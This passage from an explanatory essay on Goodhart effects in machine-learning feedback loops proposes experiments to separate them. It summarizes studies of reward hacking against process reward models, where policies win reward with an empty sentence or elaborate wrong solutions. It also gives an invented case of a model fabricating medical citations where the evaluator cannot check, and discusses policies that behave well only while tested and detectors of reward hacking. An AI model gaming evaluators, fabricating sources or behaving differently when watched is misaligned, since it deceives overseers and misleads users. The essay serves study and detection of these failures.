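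Suppose a lender uses house prices to judge how safe its loans are, because in its old data prices stayed close to what local incomes could support. At $374,000, that relationship no longer holds. This is an extremal effect, even though the website has only been refitting its forecast. Retraining keeps the forecast accurate, but it does not protect the lender because it does not keep prices in line with incomes.

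Causal effects continue after a policy starts to optimize. If the answer site's language model writes the top answer, that answer still gets extra votes because of its position. The parked car also raises average speed by changing the traffic.

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim expects causal mistakes to appear when AI systems are fully deployed rather than in limited tests, because test designers usually understand the causes involved and restrict what the system can do. Demski and Garrabrant put the causal effect second, before the extremal one. Each order can be right for some systems, since a causal effect becomes possible once a system's outputs change the world. A crime forecast that directs patrols does this from its first day of use, while a language model in a closed test may not do so for years.

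### Which reading survives

The layers reading fits this evidence best, provided that the layers can appear in any order and some can later disappear. The regressional effect is present whenever someone selects on an imperfect measure. Each of the other effects has its own condition: outputs leave the evaluator's range, actions change what people measure, or someone with a different goal learns how the measure works. These conditions can begin separately, so a site whose ranking rule leaks before launch could face adversarial effects before its first refit. They can also end, as when engineers retrain an evaluator on new outputs or agents move to a problem where they have seen no cheating.

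The effects follow an order in time only within the steps towards one exploit under one training recipe. The view that their order reflects capability holds up better if we treat capability as a limit on what a system can exploit. An agent that cannot edit code cannot tamper with tests. Among agents that can edit code, tampering seems to depend more on their training and on what they have just seen accepted than on their capability.

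## Tests that separate the effects

Since each Goodhart effect has its own condition, an experimenter can remove one condition at a time and check whether the gap between proxy and goal closes:

| Effect | What to change | What to measure | What result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Only the measure: score the selected cases again, with independent error | The average true score of the selected cases | It matches the prediction of the shrinkage formula |
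| Causal | Find cases that already have a high proxy instead of producing them | The true scores of found and produced cases with the same proxy | The found cases are better |
| Extremal | Retrain the evaluator on current outputs | How far its scores for such outputs are from the true scores | The gap closes, and the same number of labels on old outputs does not close it |
| Adversarial | Move the evaluator's weak point to other outputs | Where the exploit occurs | The exploit follows the weak point |

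### Noise, causes and range

The regressional test needs a prediction made in advance. In the earlier example, the best of 1,000 items scores 4.6 and has a predicted true score of 2.3. Suppose the site finds such a winner in each of 100 batches and scores every winner once more. If noise explains the whole gap, the new scores will average 2.3, with a standard error of about 0.12. An average of 1.5 would point to another effect or to heavy-tailed error, for which the formula does not hold. An average of 3 would suggest that the two measures share an error, so the site would need a different second measure.

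The causal test relies on the fact that the causal effect disappears under sampling alone, as Garrabrant noted in the original list of effects. Suppose the answer site shows answers in random order, and experts rate those that reach 70% approval at 70 out of 100 on average. The site also pins some randomly chosen answers to the top of the page, and those that reach 70% approval average only 55. Both groups include lucky answers, so most of the 15-point difference probably comes from the pinning.

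For a trained policy, the found cases would be answers from the starting policy that happen to score as high as the trained policy's answers, but there may not be any. If the starting policy reaches such a score once in a billion answers, no practical search will find one, and a comparison at lower scores is a poor guide to answers with scores that high.

The extremal test needs a control, because new labels also reduce ordinary noise. Engineers could collect 5,000 expert judgements on the policy's current answers and another 5,000 on answers from the starting policy, fit one evaluator to each set, and have both score the same held-out current answers. If both evaluators' scores are close to the experts' judgements, the original evaluator had too little data. If only the evaluator trained on current answers comes close, the policy had moved outside the range of answers the original evaluator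 was trained on. The engineers should judge this from the scores rather than from whether the policy improves, since Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimized policies rarely recovered after the evaluator was retrained.

### The causal test for agency

The adversarial test is based on a definition of agency from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

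In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%.

| Setting | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance if it heads left | Better choice |
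|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Ice usually reverses the move (p = 0.25) | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Both changes | 70% | 30% | Right |

If the mouse switches direction whenever the better choice changes, it was heading right because of the cheese. If it heads right in all four settings, it may just have a habit of turning right. The mouse must be able to find out about each change, for example over many trials, because even a capable mouse would go the wrong way if someone moved the cheese once without warning.

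A further test separates what the mouse wants from what is only useful to it. Suppose the cheese's arrival no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The answer site could use this step to look for a rival goal by removing product names from all answers, so that votes no longer lead to sales. A software seller who wanted votes only for the sales would stop gaming them, while an author who enjoyed being popular would carry on. But the site has to think of sales as a possible goal before it can run this test. Kenton and colleagues point out that if an experimenter leaves the real goal out of the model, their method labels the causes of that goal as the goal. Here the site would conclude that the seller wants votes for their own sake.

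A thermostat on its own fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning similarly. A frozen policy fails because it generally keeps acting as before when its actions start to have different effects. The training process passes because it would have produced a different policy under those effects.

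Language models complicate this, because a frozen one can still read about a change and respond to it, much as the Hugging Face agents responded to a check that they had only inferred from a paper. So it makes sense to run the adversarial test in two ways:

- *Tell the frozen policy* that the weak point has moved. If the exploit follows, the policy is modelling its evaluator.
- *Retrain the policy* against an evaluator whose weak point has moved. If the exploit follows only now, the training process is finding errors, and there is no evidence that the policy itself models anything.

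A loop can pass the retraining version of the test even if engineers only refit the model. Suppose people in the coin example stop responding to predictions, so ε falls from 0.2 to 0. Ordinary retraining then moves θ from 0.25 to 0.2, and a procedure that steers the coin moves it from 0.333 to 0.2. Both procedures respond to the change in the effects of their predictions. To distinguish them, we have to check where θ settles when ε is not zero.

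The same issue comes up in an example from Kenton and colleagues. A proposed safeguard for recommenders rewards the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it gains nothing by changing the user. But if engineers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predicted clicks and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues say this can be interpreted as goal-directed influence on the user. The coin example is a reason for some caution about that interpretation, because simple refitting also produces this kind of dependence.

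### Rewording a policy's answers

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three on mathematics: two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion.

They first edited existing solutions. Rewording, padding, shortening or reordering the text changed the average scores of the two larger models by at most 0.04. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's average score by 0.78 but the Skywork model's by only 0.15. The results are less clear for solutions paired with unrelated questions. The paper says Skywork detected the mismatch and Qwen mostly did not, but its table of averages shows a larger fall for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

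Next, they searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string they optimized on eight solutions raised the small Skywork model's average score on eight other solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The same method raised the larger Skywork model's score only from 0.32 to 0.38 and lowered the Qwen model's score.

Finally, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork model providing the score, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. This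 earned full reward because the Qwen model checks for wrong steps, and the sentence contained no mathematics to mark as wrong.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy trained against Skywork had learned by having its solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain, a share they attribute to style.

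Rewording changes one cause of the score and leaves the mathematics alone, so this is good evidence of a causal effect in which the policy raised the proxy partly through wording that has no bearing on correctness. The paper's "content component", the other 57% of the gain, need not be better reasoning. Accuracy in training stayed close to zero, and rewording an elaborate wrong solution leaves it elaborate, which could account for some of the remaining gain.

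The 43% also lacks a control, because the paper does not report how rewording affects the untrained policy's scores under the same reward model. If rewording also lowered those scores by 0.05, only 0.119 of the drop would be specific to training, and the share due to style would fall to 30%. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, but that was with the larger Skywork model.

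The gap between 0.02 and 0.169 might indicate an extremal effect, in which wording matters little for ordinary solutions but a lot for the unusual ones that training produces. This is only a suggestion, because the two figures come from different reward models. Scoring both kinds of solution with the small model, before and after rewording, would settle the question with fairly little compute.

The experiment also comes close to the retraining version of the adversarial test. Starting from the same policy and the same problems, training produced elaborate wrong solutions against one evaluator and an empty sentence against the other, so the exploit changed with the evaluator's weakness. The evaluators differed in several ways at once, so this is not a clean test. Even a clean one would show only that training finds whatever evaluator errors are available, because Tiwari and colleagues did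 not test whether a frozen policy would respond to being told about a different evaluator.

### Detecting drift that the model causes

In a predictive loop, the more basic difficulty is to tell whether the model is changing its data at all. The world also changes for other reasons, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue that real shifts are rarely purely one or the other. They write the data distribution at time t as a mixture:

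Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Here D(θ) is the response to the model, Pₜ is the part that changes independently of it, and αₜ is that outside part's share. A large outside share makes feedback easier to handle. If the share is always at least one half, the usual guarantee for retraining holds for data up to twice as sensitive to the model. But retraining then has to track the outside changes, and it does badly if they are fast.

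Logs can sometimes narrow down the cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) used simulated data to show that different causes leave different patterns. For example, a change in how the outcome arises can lower accuracy while the inputs look the same. Ordinary drift detectors, however, show only that something has changed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them on simulated feedback. One, which monitors the inputs, usually detected the drift but could not attribute it to the model. The other, which monitors the model's errors, never detected the drift because the feedback was making the predictions more accurate.

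Attribution usually requires some randomness in the predictions. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a little random noise to each published prediction and check whether the next prediction depends on it. If the dependence is linear, its strength is

β = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

Trends, seasons and regression to the mean all affect the next prediction, but none of them can be correlated with noise that a computer has just generated. A nonzero β must therefore come from feedback. The method also works when nobody knows how the feedback happens, which matters in companies where many models use one another's outputs.

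The noise can be small if there are enough cases. Suppose today's prediction normally determines tomorrow's to within a standard deviation of 0.5, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100,000 cases, the standard error of β is about 0.016, so a β of 0.05 would be easy to detect. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.16, and the same feedback would be too small to detect. Wager and colleagues recovered the approximate shape of feedback they had added to real search-engine logs, but did not report a test on naturally occurring feedback.

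Gower-Winter and colleagues change the predictions more drastically. They divide the range of an input into blocks, like the squares of a checkerboard, and give every case in a block the same prediction regardless of the truth. After a fixed number of cases they swap the predictions. If a favourable prediction attracts more cases of the same kind, the growth in cases should move from block to block with each swap. There is no reason to expect outside change to follow that schedule.

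In simulations, this method reliably detected strong feedback and handled both sudden and gradual outside change, unless sudden changes came faster than the swaps. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. Without feedback, it raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs. The upper end is much too high for a test with a 1% significance level, although Gower-Winter and colleagues consider the rate low.

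They also found that detection became harder once a deployed model had pushed the data into a stable state. At that point the model still shapes the data, but the data no longer change. A team that starts testing only after the loop has settled may therefore find no drift and wrongly conclude that there is no feedback.

A simpler method looks for an effect on outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign yes-or-no predictions at random and compare the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b, they estimate the number of cases required in each group, at the 5% level, as

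N = 3.84 · [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

For rates of 60% and 50%, this gives 190. At that size, the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes nearly 400, as with the patrols earlier. For rates of 51% and 50%, the formula gives about 19,000, and an 80% chance takes about 39,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the available number of cases.

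They tried the method on data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They used position as a stand-in for the prediction and clicks as the outcome. Position affected clicks on men's items, but they found no effect for women's. The effect for men's items was so small that they detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. The method can also miss large effects that cancel out. If a prediction of success encourages half of all students and makes the other half complacent, the average outcome may not change.

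*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, teams can identify the effect of predictions from logs alone, without an experiment. In most systems the inputs completely determine the prediction, so we cannot separate its effect from theirs. One exception is a system that publishes only coarse predictions. Suppose a hospital flags every patient whose estimated risk is above 70%. Patients at 69% and 71% are almost alike, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the flag.

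All of these methods can show that a loop is closed, but not that the proxy has failed or that the system gains anything from the changes it causes.

### One pair of curves, two explanations

The same observed change can have different causes. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that input data may shift because the population has changed or because a fault has corrupted the records. In their experiments, separating these two causes generally gave better estimates of how well a model was working. The following invented example applies the idea to a proxy and a goal.

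A company trains a language model to answer equal numbers of medical and legal questions. Its reward model can look up court cases but not medical studies. In the reward model's training data, references were nearly always genuine, and answers with more of them were better. During training, the language model starts to invent medical studies. The reward model gives an answer with invented studies 90 points, and experts give it 10. The two scores agree for all other answers.

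| Stage of training | Score of other answers | Share with invented studies | Average reward | Average expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| Halfway | 70 | 10% | 72 | 64 |
| End | 70 | 35% | 77 | 49 |

At the end, 70% of medical answers contain an invented study, and no legal answer contains an invented case. Two explanations fit:

- *Habit.* The reward model is wrong about invented studies because it hardly ever saw any, which is an extremal effect. Training rewarded them in medical answers and punished invented cases in legal ones, so the model learned a different habit for each subject.
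- *Modelling.* The model invents references wherever it believes that the evaluator cannot check them, which is adversarial in the manipulation sense.

Both explanations predict the same answers under the original conditions, so both fit every log the company has. Retraining the reward model on current answers would not distinguish them either. It would lower the scores of the stored answers to about 49, but both explanations already assume that the old scores were wrong.

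The company therefore freezes the model and asks it 400 new questions, half of them medical. It tells the model, in a randomly chosen half of each subject, that the evaluator can look up court cases but not studies. In the other half, it tells the model the reverse. The explanations now disagree about that other half:

| When told that the evaluator can check only studies | Habit | Modelling |
|---|---|---|
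| Medical answers with invented studies | 70% | 0% |
| Legal answers with invented cases | 0% | 70% |

If invented references move to the legal answers, the company has good evidence of modelling, though not of a rival goal. Habit cannot easily explain the move, because training never rewarded an invented court case. If the invented references stay in the medical answers, that is weaker evidence for habit, because the model may not have believed the message. Retraining the model against a reward model that really has the new blind spot would not separate the explanations, because invented cases would then earn a high reward and probably spread under either one.

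### Where the tests run out

The tests for the regressional, causal and extremal effects all need someone to measure the true goal, at least on a sample. Tiwari and colleagues could use competition problems with known answers, but most goals have no such answers, and expert checks are slow and expensive. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a policy that is right 50% of the time from one that is right 45% of the time, experts must check nearly 1,600 answers from each. If the experts miss the same errors as the evaluator, the tests will show no gap.

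Even with good measurements, we usually cannot divide a gap into shares for each effect. Suppose an honest answer in an ordinary position has 100 readers, half of whom approve. The top position doubles the readers, and a confident tone raises approval to 80%:

| | Plain tone | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 50 votes | 80 votes |
| Top position | 100 votes | 160 votes |

With both advantages, the answer gets 110 extra votes. Removing the top position takes away 80 of them, and removing the tone takes away 60, for a total of 140. If we start from the honest answer and add one advantage at a time, position adds 50 votes and tone adds 30, for a total of 80. Both calculations are correct, and their totals differ because the effects multiply. A figure such as "43% style" therefore depends on what else was present when the researchers removed the style.

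Interventions also have drawbacks in a live system. The checkerboard method deliberately gives some people wrong predictions, which would be hard to defend in a hospital. Ordinary A/B tests are easier to justify, but feedback can distort their results. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, a 2023 paper, considers two versions of a recommender that both retrain on the combined data, so each learns from behaviour the other has caused. Training each version only on its own data avoids this, but it leaves each with less data and makes the results noisier.

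A permanent control group is often a reasonable compromise. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) describes a ranking system that gives a small group of content producers an average score, whatever the model predicts for them. Engineers can use this group to retrain the model and to detect when it has stopped being useful. *Algometrics* (2026), which is about financial forecasting, recommends treating random or staggered release as both a measuring tool and a way to try out products. This seems right for any system whose effects can't be determined from its logs.

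Intent is harder to test than any of this. A policy that recognises the adversarial test may behave well until it is over, so a negative result is weak evidence about a capable policy's intent. Researchers can also read the policy's written reasoning, but then they rely on it being honest and complete.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) measured how much a detector relies on such reasoning. They trained a small model to recognise exploits in the transcripts of AI agents working at a computer terminal. It had an AUC of 0.947 with the reasoning, 0.621 when they removed it, and 0.763 when they trained a new detector on transcripts without it. Large language models acting as judges lost much less, with their AUC falling from 0.947 to 0.917 without the reasoning. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of exploits they caught fell from 62% to 44%.

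These figures are about recognising an exploit, which is easier than explaining it. The agents in the exploit transcripts had been told to look for exploits, so anyone who inferred a rival goal from their actions alone would have been wrong.
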